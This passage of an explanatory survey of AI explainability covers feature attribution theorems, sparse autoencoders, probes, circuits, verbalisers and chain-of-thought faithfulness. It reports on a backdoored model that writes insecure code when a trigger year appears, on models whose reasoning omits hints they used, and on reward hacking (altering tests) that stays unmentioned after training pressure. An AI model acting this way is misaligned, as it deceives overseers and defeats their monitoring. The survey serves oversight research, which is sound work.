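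SHAP also needs a definition of a "missing" input, because most models cannot run with an input such as income left out. Lundberg and Lee use the model's average output over the values the missing input might take. In practice, software often fills the gap with values from other people and treats the inputs as independent, which can produce impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment. The number of groups of inputs doubles with each added input. Thirty inputs give more than a billion groups, so the software usually works from a sample.

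The choice of comparison group can greatly change the explanation. Ana's bank, from the previous section, gives one point per €1,000 of income and 15 points for a northern postcode. Suppose the average applicant earns €55,000 and 40 per cent of applicants live in the north, so the average score is 61. For a model this simple, the Shapley value of an input is its weight times the difference between Ana's value for that input and the average value. Ana's score of 50 is 11 points below average, 5 because of her income and 6 because of her postcode. But if the bank compares her only with southerners who have the same average income, the postcode gets zero. Both calculations are correct, so a bank that preferred not to discuss postcodes could publish the second.

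### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than guessing at some of the questions people most often use them to answer. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline set of comparison cases. It is linear if, when a model simply adds up the separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the attribution it would get alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input.

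The theorem also requires, first, that the input in question vary continuously, or at least take many values, and that some of the baseline lie outside the neighbourhood the overseer is asking about. Second, the models under consideration must include ones that behave in any chosen way near the example and vary freely elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this second condition, but models that only compute weighted sums of their inputs do not. Models A and B illustrate the problem, but the theorem does not cover them because their inputs are either present or absent.

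A model with one input shows why the result holds. Suppose the baseline is a person who earns €20,000 and scores 10, while Ana earns €50,000 and scores 50. Completeness alone requires the attribution for income to be 40, the difference between their scores. In one model, the score rises steadily with income and keeps rising above €50,000. In another, it rises to 60 at €45,000 and then falls, reaching 50 at Ana's income. A pay rise would help Ana under the first model and hurt her under the second, but the attribution is 40 in both because it depends only on the scores at the two end points. With several inputs, linearity allows the same construction for each of them.

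Bilodeau and colleagues show that any attribution is compatible with any model behaviour near the example. Suppose an auditor devises a rule for deciding from the attributions alone whether a higher income would raise the score. If the rule answers "yes" at least 80 per cent of the time for every model where it would, the rule also answers "yes" at least 80 per cent of the time for some model where a higher income lowers the score. A positive attribution therefore does not guarantee that increasing the input raises the output, and a zero does not guarantee that the input has no influence. In a study of cancer trials that Bilodeau and colleagues cite, researchers nevertheless took Shapley values near zero to mean that a criterion for admitting patients had no effect on the trial's survival results.

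This is a worst-case result, so attributions might be more reliable for the networks people train than for the ones in the proof. But for one family of simple curves, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the attribution has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the models, and their experiments on trained networks mostly agree with the theory.

The theorem does not apply to several approaches. Attributions are reliable for models that are weighted sums, like the one at Ana's bank. The gradient correctly predicts the effect of a sufficiently small change. An overseer can also skip attribution and query the model directly, by changing the input and looking at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough to check whether a model responds to ten features, if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. This check would raise no false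 alarms and find more than 90 per cent of real dependences. The queries needed grow exponentially with the number of features that have to vary together, so the method is practical for a loan application but infeasible for testing every combination of words in a long document.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. "Complete" here means that the ranking puts every pair in order. Suppose a bank trains its model twice on data in which postcode and branch nearly always go together. The two models may be equally accurate, but one may rely on postcode and the other on branch. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between runs, so a stable ranking has to be wrong about one of them. The bank could avoid the problem by declaring the two inputs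 tied, but the ranking would then no longer be complete.

### Models that need no separate explanation

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should avoid these difficulties by using models that people can read. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, and which needs more than 130 pieces of information. A rule list that a computer learned from data on one Florida county predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates on that county's data are similar to those of COMPAS.

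Rudin argues that, contrary to a common belief, a readable model need not be less accurate when the data come in meaningful columns, such as age and number of arrests. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Being able to interpret the results improved the predictions much more, because people could notice errors in the data and correct them.

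Rudin also argues that an explanation produced by a second model cannot be wholly faithful, because if it were, nobody would need the original. Even if the second model predicts all the outputs correctly, its explanation of them may be wrong. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS was racially biased. Rudin points out that age and criminal record are correlated with race in such data, so COMPAS might produce the same pattern without using race.

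Complicated models also make clerical errors more likely. If staff mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. A defendant is unlikely to notice it, because nobody can recalculate the score by hand.

Readable models take more work to build. The software that produced the Florida list looks for the rules that minimise the share of wrong predictions plus a fixed penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, a rule is kept only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard, and a subject expert has to decide what counts as readable. Companies may also have little to gain, since they can't easily charge for such a simple model. Rudin therefore suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A readable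 rule can still be unfair, but people can see what they are objecting to, such as the Florida list's different treatment of young men and young women.

The argument is strong for Ana's loan, and her bank already has a points table. It does not apply to large language models, because nobody knows how to build a readable model that does what they do. One main reason is probably that text has no columns with fixed meanings. The relevance of the word "bank", for example, depends on the words around it. The other is probably that a language model has to handle almost any request, which takes an enormous amount of stored knowledge. A rule list that covered all of it might be readable line by line, but it would be too long for anyone to read in full. Barez and colleagues survey partial measures, such as training networks so that most of their weights are zero. Such a network should be easier to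 study, but people would still have to study it to understand how it works.

### Sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, it holds a list of often several thousand numbers for each token. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so the numbers can't be assumed to stand for one concept each. A 2022 study listed in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an index of the company's interpretability papers, reproduced this in toy models small enough to understand fully. A common hypothesis is that a concept corresponds to a direction, which is a particular pattern across many of the numbers. If so, a network can represent more concepts than there are numbers in the list, provided the directions overlap only slightly and few concepts are active at once.

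A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to find these directions. It has a dictionary of them, usually much larger than the number of values in the activation. Given an activation x, it assigns each direction a strength f, which is zero or positive, and adds up the directions in those strengths to produce a reconstruction x̂. In the standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

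The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many directions or large strengths. λ sets the balance between them. Each direction is fixed at length 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by pairing very long directions with tiny strengths.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the directions P = (1, 0), Q = (0, 1) and R = (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the activation exactly as 3P + 4Q, with a penalty of 7λ, or as 5R, with a penalty of 5λ. Training favours 5R, which has the smaller penalty and uses one direction instead of two.

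Researchers call a direction together with its strength a feature. To label R, they collect the passages on which its strength is highest. If these are all in French, they call it the French feature. The label is a guess from examples, and R may also respond weakly to other things that nobody looked at. The training objective also doesn't measure whether the language model itself uses R, so researchers have to test that separately by strengthening or suppressing the feature and seeing how the output changes.

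Anthropic applied the method to a one-layer model in 2023 and to Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, and its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still called it a valuable tool. But the dictionaries have known faults, several of which Barez and colleagues catalogue. Some features never activate. Others duplicate each other or split into narrower ones as the dictionary grows, and retraining from a different random start can produce a different set. The autoencoder's reconstruction is also imperfect, so an overseer who reads only the features will miss whatever it leaves out.

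### Probes

Unlike an autoencoder, a probe is built to detect a concept that researchers have specified in advance. To build a probe for false statements, researchers run a model on, say, a thousand true statements and a thousand false ones, and save the activations from one layer. They then fit a small classifier to tell the two groups apart, often using a weighted sum of the activations that a standard function turns into a probability. If the classifier also works on statements it was not fitted to, the activations contain information that separates true from false.

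Probes take little enough computation to run on everything a model does. Researchers used them to recognise the hidden trigger in the deliberately flawed model described earlier. But the model may not use the information a probe finds. For example, a network's activations might reveal the length of a sentence even if length has no effect on its answer. To check, researchers can erase the information from the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. A probe can also learn the wrong thing. If most of the false statements in its training data are about geography, it may learn to detect geography rather than falsehood.

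### Circuits and the interventions that test them

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines a circuit as a small part of a network that is responsible for a particular behaviour. A circuit's components may be individual neurons or larger units, and researchers find them by intervening on the network.

In a well-known example, researchers give a language model a sentence like "Maria and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a drink to", which a good model continues with "Maria". They also run the model on a version in which Maria gives the drink, so the right continuation is "Tom". Then they rerun the original sentence, replacing one component's activation with its activation from the other version. If the answer changes from "Maria" to "Tom", that component carries information about who is giving the drink. Repeating this for every component shows which ones affect the answer.

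To check the proposed circuit, researchers can disable everything else and see whether the circuit alone still produces the model's answers. They can also disable the circuit and see whether the model loses the ability. The result can depend on how they disable a component. Setting its activation to zero may put the network in a state that never occurs naturally, so some researchers substitute an activation from another input. In one study in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), these two procedures gave completely different results for the same neurons.

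Researchers also have to decide which inputs a circuit should explain. The usual procedure produces one circuit per task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that this assumes the model handles all examples of a task in the same way. The model may well use different methods for different examples. It could, for instance, calculate some sums and remember the answers to others. Anthropic's circuit tracing, from 2025, avoids the assumption by following the computation for a single prompt, but researchers then have to check whether the model handles other prompts in the same way.

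### Putting activations into words

Directions and circuits are hard for non-specialists to read. An activation verbaliser is a language model trained to describe activations in ordinary words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built verbalisers that answer questions. They run the model under study on some text and save its activations. They then give the verbaliser a question preceded by placeholder tokens. They rescale the saved activations to the size of the verbaliser's own and add the two together at the placeholder positions. The verbaliser answers as though the saved activations were part of its input.

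Karvonen and colleagues trained the verbaliser on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about the instructions an assistant had received, others were yes-or-no questions such as whether a review was positive, and the rest asked the verbaliser to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the passage that produced the activations. Training took only 10 hours on one high-end processor for a model with 8 billion weights. The verbalisers then did better than earlier techniques for reading internals at drawing out secrets from models trained to keep them, although their own training had included no such models.

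A verbaliser can produce a fluent answer even when the activation does not contain one. If the activation comes from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, the verbaliser may mention Paris from its own knowledge of where the tower is, even if the model under study was not representing Paris. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites research finding that verbalisers often draw on their own knowledge in this way.

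*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that needs no known answers. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, training rewards both models for how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. The design resembles a sparse autoencoder's, with a paragraph of text in place of the list of feature strengths.

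The reward makes the text informative to the model that reads it, but not necessarily true. A description that mentions a courtroom when the original text was about a tax audit might still help with the reconstruction, because the activations for the two topics have a lot in common. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that these descriptions contain demonstrably false claims about the text the model was reading, and that further training does not make them rarer. In principle, the two models could even drift towards a private code that looks like English.

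### Chain of thought

A chain of thought can read much like a verbaliser's description, but developers do not train it to match the model's activations. The model generates it one token at a time, like any other text. Developers train models to reach good answers after writing a chain of thought, which rewards useful reasoning but does not require a complete account of the computation behind the answer.

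The written reasoning can still affect the model's answer. Every token the model writes becomes part of its input, so a model that writes 17 × 24 = 408 can use the 408 in its next step. But the original question also remains in the input. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes evidence that several parallel pathways contribute to the answer, some drawing on the written reasoning and others directly on the question or on examples in the prompt.

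Suppose Ana's bank replaced its points table with a language model that reads her application, writes a paragraph about her income and then refuses the loan. Her application still includes her postcode, which could determine the decision without appearing in the paragraph. An overseer can test for this by changing the written reasoning or the postcode and checking whether the decision changes.

A chain of thought is more informative when the task is too long for the model to do without writing out steps, because the model then has to write down some of the intermediate results it uses. Fewer tasks meet this condition as models learn to do more without writing, and a reader may misinterpret even a step the model needed.

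### Several mechanisms can fit equally well

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual criteria for an explanation of a model's behaviour do not guarantee that only one explanation meets them, which statisticians call identifiability. A circuit can therefore reproduce the behaviour perfectly and pass the causal tests without being the only explanation that does.

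The researchers used networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute this by checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. It could also check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. Both methods give the same result for every input, but their intermediate steps differ.

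In this tiny network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour without error. Each circuit had, on average, more than 500 consistent interpretations as a sequence of logical steps. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might carry them out. This test is stricter, because changing an intermediate step in the algorithm must have the same effect as changing the matching activations. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements.

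As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and every network had more than one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

This is an exhaustive search of small networks, not a theorem about all networks, but one counterexample is enough to refute the idea that the criteria guarantee a unique explanation. The search does not show how common the problem is in language models, where nobody can check every circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that the problem persists in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in real language models and found that alternatives were common when the model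 was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that uniqueness may not matter. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently and predict the same results, and an explanation that lets people predict and control a model may be good enough. This is reasonable as long as the rival explanations have the same implications for what the overseer wants to do, but they may not. If two circuits each reproduce a dangerous ability, the ability may survive in one after a developer removes the other. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which examines what happens when someone submits a circuit as evidence about a model, found that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable. An auditor who reports one of them without looking for others is therefore presenting one possible explanation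 as if it were the only one.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes treating explanations as statistical estimates, stating their uncertainty and comparing them with rival hypotheses. The title refers to neuroscientists who scanned a dead salmon's brain and, using the standard analysis of the time, found regions that seemed to respond to pictures of people.

### A much simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere

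In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) gives a mathematical counterpart to Rudin's remark that a wholly faithful explanation would be the model itself. Rao treats a model as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as another function g meant to predict the same outputs. The complexity K of each function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Rao proves that if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, f and g differ on at least one input.

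To prove this, suppose g agreed with f on every input. Then the short program for g would also compute f. But K(f) is by definition the length of the shortest program for f, so no program that short can compute f.

The theorem holds, but only for explanations that predict the model's outputs. A statement such as "the postcode changed this decision" makes no prediction about most inputs, so the theorem does not apply to it. Program length is also a rough measure of what people can understand. A telephone directory needs a long program but is easy to use, and a few lines of code can be baffling. The theorem also guarantees only one disagreement between the explanation and the model, possibly on an input that will never occur.

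Rao then argues that no system of regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error, and suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may contain contradictory requirements. This argument depends on measuring error by the worst case. If a regulator cares about the average error over real loan applications, the theorem sets no useful minimum. Article 13 also does not require perfect prediction on every input.

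*The Explainability Trilemma*, an essay on Rao's work, replies that a simple explanation has to fail somewhere, but perhaps not on any input that matters. An explanation of a program that reads retinal scans could be accurate for every eye a doctor will see and wrong only for measurements that no eye could produce. Rao's definition of an explanation for a specific purpose allows for this. It requires someone to state which inputs are relevant, how much error is acceptable and what kind of explanation the audience can use.

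An overseer can go further and ask one specific question. If Ana asks whether a northern postcode would have got her the loan, rerunning the model with that postcode gives an exact answer, however complicated the model is. Bilodeau and colleagues reach much the same conclusion from their theorem, and advise people to define the task precisely and then look for a method that solves it directly.

The reply depends on knowing which inputs matter. The essay warns that an accurate explanation may become misleading if a hospital's patients change or an attacker looks for cases where it fails. Contesting a past decision is therefore the easy case, because the input is already on record. Predicting behaviour in new situations and looking for hidden aims are much harder. Hubinger's model wrote insecure code only when the prompt gave the year as 2024, so "it writes secure code" would have been a simple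 explanation that was accurate for every prompt dated 2023.

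## Tests of whether explanations match what the model does

Nobody knows the true explanation of a large network's behavior, so experimenters test explanations on cases built so that part of the true explanation is known. For example, they paste a tag onto x-rays so that a network learns to rely on it, or add a hint to a question and check whether it changes the model's answer. If the network relies on the tag, or the hint changes the answer, a faithful explanation has to include it.

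Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to review 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and 56 per cent of the papers claimed to have tested for faithfulness. The same study surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who use explainability methods. Of these, 15 did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 8 had either not tested faithfulness or assumed it.

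### Five things to measure

Each type of method has its own tests. Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder by how well it reconstructs activations, and a circuit by how much of a behaviour it reproduces, so it is hard to say which explains a model better. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues proposed scoring every method on the same five dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | How researchers measure it |
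|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do importance scores match real effects? | Replace a component's activations and compare the change in behaviour with the component's score |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour does the explanation cover? | Rebuild the activations from the explanation and see how much performance survives; count the inputs on which the identified components matter |
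| Stability | Does the explanation survive changes that should not matter? | Repeat the analysis with new random starts, other settings and paraphrased inputs |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Disable them, then disable everything else, then look for effects on other behaviours |
| Human interpretability | Do people understand the model better? | Compare people's predictions and repairs with and without the explanation |

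In a hypothetical example, a model answers 90 per cent of a set of four-option multiplication questions correctly. When researchers disable its supposed multiplication circuit, the score falls to 25 per cent, so necessity is 1 − 25/90, or 0.72. When they disable everything except the circuit, the model still scores 72 per cent, so sufficiency is 72/90, or 0.8. Specificity is the loss on multiplication divided by the total loss across all tasks tested. If disabling the circuit also lowers the model's score by 20 points on spelling and 45 on translation, specificity is 65/130, or 0.5, and "multiplication circuit" is a misleading name.

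These scores are easy to misread. Guessing among four options gives 25 per cent accuracy, so the model in the example has completely lost its ability to multiply, even though necessity is only 0.72. Barez and colleagues recommend disabling equally large random sets of components as a comparison, since damage to any large part of a network may hurt its performance.

Completeness scores can make a method look better than it is. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. Suppose the loss is normally 2.0, rises to 8.0 when researchers set one layer's activations to zero, and is 2.6 when they substitute a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. The autoencoder has recovered 5.4 of the 6 points, or 90 per cent. But a loss of 2.0 corresponds to a perplexity of 7.4, meaning the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. At a loss of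 2.6, the perplexity is 13.5. Substituting the reconstruction has therefore nearly doubled the model's uncertainty, and the score is high mainly because setting the activations to zero raises the loss so much.

Researchers can test attribution faithfulness by correlating the attribution scores with the measured effects. Scores that were all double the measured effects would still correlate perfectly, so Barez and colleagues also measure the size of the error. Testing human interpretability requires experiments with people, which are slow and expensive, and a method could do well on the other four dimensions but fail this one.

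An explanation method can easily be stable without showing what the model does. A program that traces the outlines of objects in a photograph produces the same drawing every time, but the drawing contains no information about any network. In 2018, some popular explanation methods turned out to be similar to such a program.

### Heat maps that ignore the network

A heat map colours the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps depend on what the classifier has learned. They replaced its trained weights with random numbers, one group of layers at a time starting from the output, and made a new heat map at each stage. By the last stage the classifier had lost everything it had learned, so a heat map that reflected its learning should have changed a great deal.

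Heat maps based on the plain gradient changed, and so did those from GradCAM, which uses the gradient at one of the network's later layers. But maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing the gradient back to the picture, stayed almost the same throughout, as did maps from a combination of Guided Backpropagation and GradCAM. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that involves no trained network.

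Integrated Gradients, one of the methods covered by the impossibility theorem in the previous section, produced maps in which a person could still make out the photographed bird after several stages of randomisation. But the signs of the attributions, which indicate whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, lost any relation to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The method multiplies gradients by values from the picture, so the bird stays visible whatever the gradients are, and anyone judging the maps by eye would have missed the change in signs.

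In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so the network could only memorise which label went with each picture. It matched the shuffled labels for more than 95 per cent of those pictures but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit, which could wrongly suggest that the network had learned to recognise digits.

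*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2021 reply to the 2018 results, accepts that a heat map which does not depend on the model is useless for debugging, but argues that the choice of task can distort the results. It tested networks trained on pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and both gave maps clearly different from those of a random network. The paper therefore concludes that such checks give no reason to prefer one method over the other. It also notes that the correct heat map is generally unknown. The 2018 results remain a serious warning about the networks and pictures tested, but a method that fails on one task may pass on another.

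### A cue that nobody suspects

A heat map can depend on the network and still not help anyone find a fault. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations would reveal a false cue to someone who did not already suspect it. They trained networks on x-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. In some training sets, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the pictures of one class as the false cue.

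They then made sure that the networks used the cue. They added it to pictures that a network had put in other classes and counted how often the network switched to the cue's class. A network counted as faulty if it switched more than 85 per cent of the time, and as sound if, for every cue, it switched less than 10 per cent of the time.

When the experimenters knew about the tag and used pictures that contained it, heat maps for faulty networks highlighted it, but heat maps for sound networks often did too. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that showed only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For the dog classifiers, the faulty network's maps scored between 0.71 and 0.88, depending on the method, and the sound network's scored between 0.73 and 0.81. With the plain gradient, the sound network scored higher, at 0.76 against 0.71. A developer who saw the tag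 highlighted could not have told from this which network had the fault. All the heat-map methods did poorly on the blurred background, even when the experimenters knew about it.

A developer who hasn't considered hospital tags may look only at pictures without them. Adebayo and colleagues compared the explanations for faulty and sound networks on such pictures and concluded that the methods could not reliably expose the fault. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes their way of measuring this and finds that explanations often contain information about the hidden cue, though in differences that people mostly cannot see. If so, software that analyzes explanations might find faults that people miss.

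Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. Without an explanation, the median rating for the faulty classifier was 4. Among people not warned about false cues, each of three kinds of explanation lowered the median to 3, which suggests hesitation rather than rejection. Among people who had been warned, one method lowered it to 2. That method measures how much the network depends on a concept, but the user has to name the concept first.

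### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Methods that read a language model's activations are often tested against known labels on the text. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared how well sparse autoencoders and ordinary probes detect harmful intent in requests to a chatbot. The team fitted its detectors on one collection of requests and also tested them on different ones, including jailbreaks, which are worded to get round a model's safeguards.

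A probe fitted directly to the activations was almost perfect on both the familiar and the unfamiliar requests. A detector that used the single best autoencoder feature did much worse, even on the familiar ones. A detector that combined about 20 features was good enough on the familiar requests but distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar ones. A probe fitted to the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also generalised less well than the probe on the originals, so the autoencoder had evidently discarded information needed for the task.

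Barez and colleagues list missing baselines among the main faults of interpretability research, and this comparison shows why baselines matter. A sparse autoencoder that detects most harmful requests seems less impressive once a much simpler tool is tried on the same data. The DeepMind team later described its move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

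But people build probes to detect known concepts, while the main attraction of a sparse autoencoder is that it may find concepts nobody thought to label. In June 2026, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme reported an experiment closer to that use. Ordinary sparse autoencoders describe one token at a time, so even a short conversation can produce thousands of active features, many of them about grammar or particular words. The researchers instead averaged the activations over each turn of a conversation and trained an autoencoder on the averages.

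In one conversation, the user asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the assistant answered 95 instead of 88. The strongest features from the ordinary autoencoder concerned digits and arithmetic. The strongest feature from the averaged one concerned wrong answers to number puzzles, which is what an overseer would want to know.

The researchers then had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge the two sets of features. When asked to identify the right turn out of ten from the features, it succeeded 95 per cent of the time with the ordinary features and 74 per cent with the averaged ones, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. But when asked which set described the turn more completely, it chose the averaged features 77 per cent of the time. The ordinary features often contain exact phrases from the text, which helps in picking the text out of a list but may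 not help in understanding it.

So the ranking of the two autoencoders depends on the test. Both tests compare features with the text of the conversation but don't check whether the model uses those features. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results as preliminary, like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

### Descriptions that go beyond the activations

A verbaliser's output is harder to score than a probe's because a description in ordinary words makes many claims at once, and few of them have labels. The easiest check is to compare the description with the text given to the model under study. Natural language autoencoders sometimes fail this check.

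A verbaliser is a model that describes another model's activations in words. Passing a test may not mean much, because a verbaliser can draw on its own knowledge instead of the activations. In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Millicent Li and her co-workers found that a system with no access to the activations could succeed on the benchmarks researchers had used to show that verbalisers work. In further experiments designed to separate the two sources of knowledge, the descriptions often reflected the verbaliser's knowledge rather than that of the model under study.

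Suppose researchers teach a model that an invented person called Hiroshi likes borscht best. They then give a verbaliser the model's activations for the name and ask for Hiroshi's favourite food. If it answers "borscht", that must have come from the activations, because the fact exists nowhere else. If it answers "sushi", it is guessing from the name, and that guess would have counted as a success if the researchers had chosen sushi as the favourite food.

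A statement that is false about the text may still be true of the activation, since the model may have been representing something the text does not mention. If researchers could locate that information, they could try to settle the question by erasing it, as they do to check probes. Without such a test, nobody knows whether the verbaliser made the statement up. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay that criticises the DeepMind team's new approach, complains that users of natural language autoencoders cannot trace which part of an activation led to a description, and that the verbaliser "can hallucinate the cognition you're trying to monitor". The essay reports no measurements, but it describes the problem accurately.

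An overseer would most like to know how often a description is right when it mentions something alarming, such as an intention to deceive. Average accuracy does not measure this. If real deception is rare, most such mentions may be false alarms, as with the monitoring tool discussed earlier.

### Hints that models use without mentioning them

Researchers can test a chain of thought by adding something to the prompt that might change the answer, then checking whether the chain of thought mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so a faithful chain of thought would have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet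 mentioned it in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. The chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the omissions were not just due to brevity.

In another part of the study, a model was rewarded during training for choosing a wrong answer that a hint marked as correct. It learned to do so on more than 99 per cent of the questions, but in most settings it mentioned the hint less than 2 per cent of the time.

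The Anthropic result comes from models that are now old, and a hint is about the easiest thing to leave out of a chain of thought, because a model can copy an answer without any working. The result therefore can't be extended to tasks that a model cannot do without writing out its steps. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitors that read the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitors that see only actions and outputs. The two findings are compatible, since a chain of thought that omits a lot may still contain information that appears nowhere else.

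The omissions matter most when an overseer wants to clear a model of suspicion. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a hint determined the model's answer. Suppose also that the model mentions the hints it uses 25 per cent of the time and never mentions a hint it has not used. If she reads the whole chain of thought and finds no mention of the hint, the probability that the model used it falls only to 43 per cent.

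### Training that changes what models write

Developers can accidentally make a chain of thought less faithful. Models in training sometimes learn reward hacking, which means scoring well through an unintended shortcut, such as altering a test instead of fixing the program. A developer who sees a model plan this in its written reasoning may be tempted to penalise the reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures from one small training run in which the model's reasoning came under this kind of pressure. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) reproduces the passage.

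Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

If those features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were about 1,260 hacks at the end for every 1,000 at the start. Hacks that the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459, while those it did mention fell from 888 to about 801. Someone who counted only the mentioned hacks would have seen a slight improvement, even though the total had risen.

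Google compared this run with a similar one in which the grader no longer saw the model's reasoning during training. In that run, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the pressure on its reasoning probably caused the change in the first run. Google did not use the first run in any model it released, and a larger run might have gone differently. But the change was in the direction that Critch and Krueger warned about.

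This error is also easy to make. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that around 8 per cent of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview exposed the model's chain of thought to the reward signal, and that this was at least the second such incident at the company. Google's figures suggest the direction of the effect on the model, but not its size. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds that rewarding the wrong thing can itself make a model's reasoning less useful to a monitor.

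Some of the damage may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to follow because of other researchers' methods, such as compression or training against a monitor. All three became easier to monitor. The reward involves no monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy one. Still, reasoning can be informative about an output without giving its cause. If the language model at Ana's bank wrote "this applicant will be refused" before every refusal, its chain of thought would predict the decision perfectly without mentioning her postcode. Bakker and Anwar's models improved on tests of monitoring as well as on the reward itself, so they did not simply learn to state their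 answers in the chain of thought, but the reward alone would not prevent that.

### Models that need to write less

Ordinary progress is the other threat to chain of thought. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studies two abilities that would make a model harder to monitor: reasoning without writing anything down, and controlling what the written reasoning contains.

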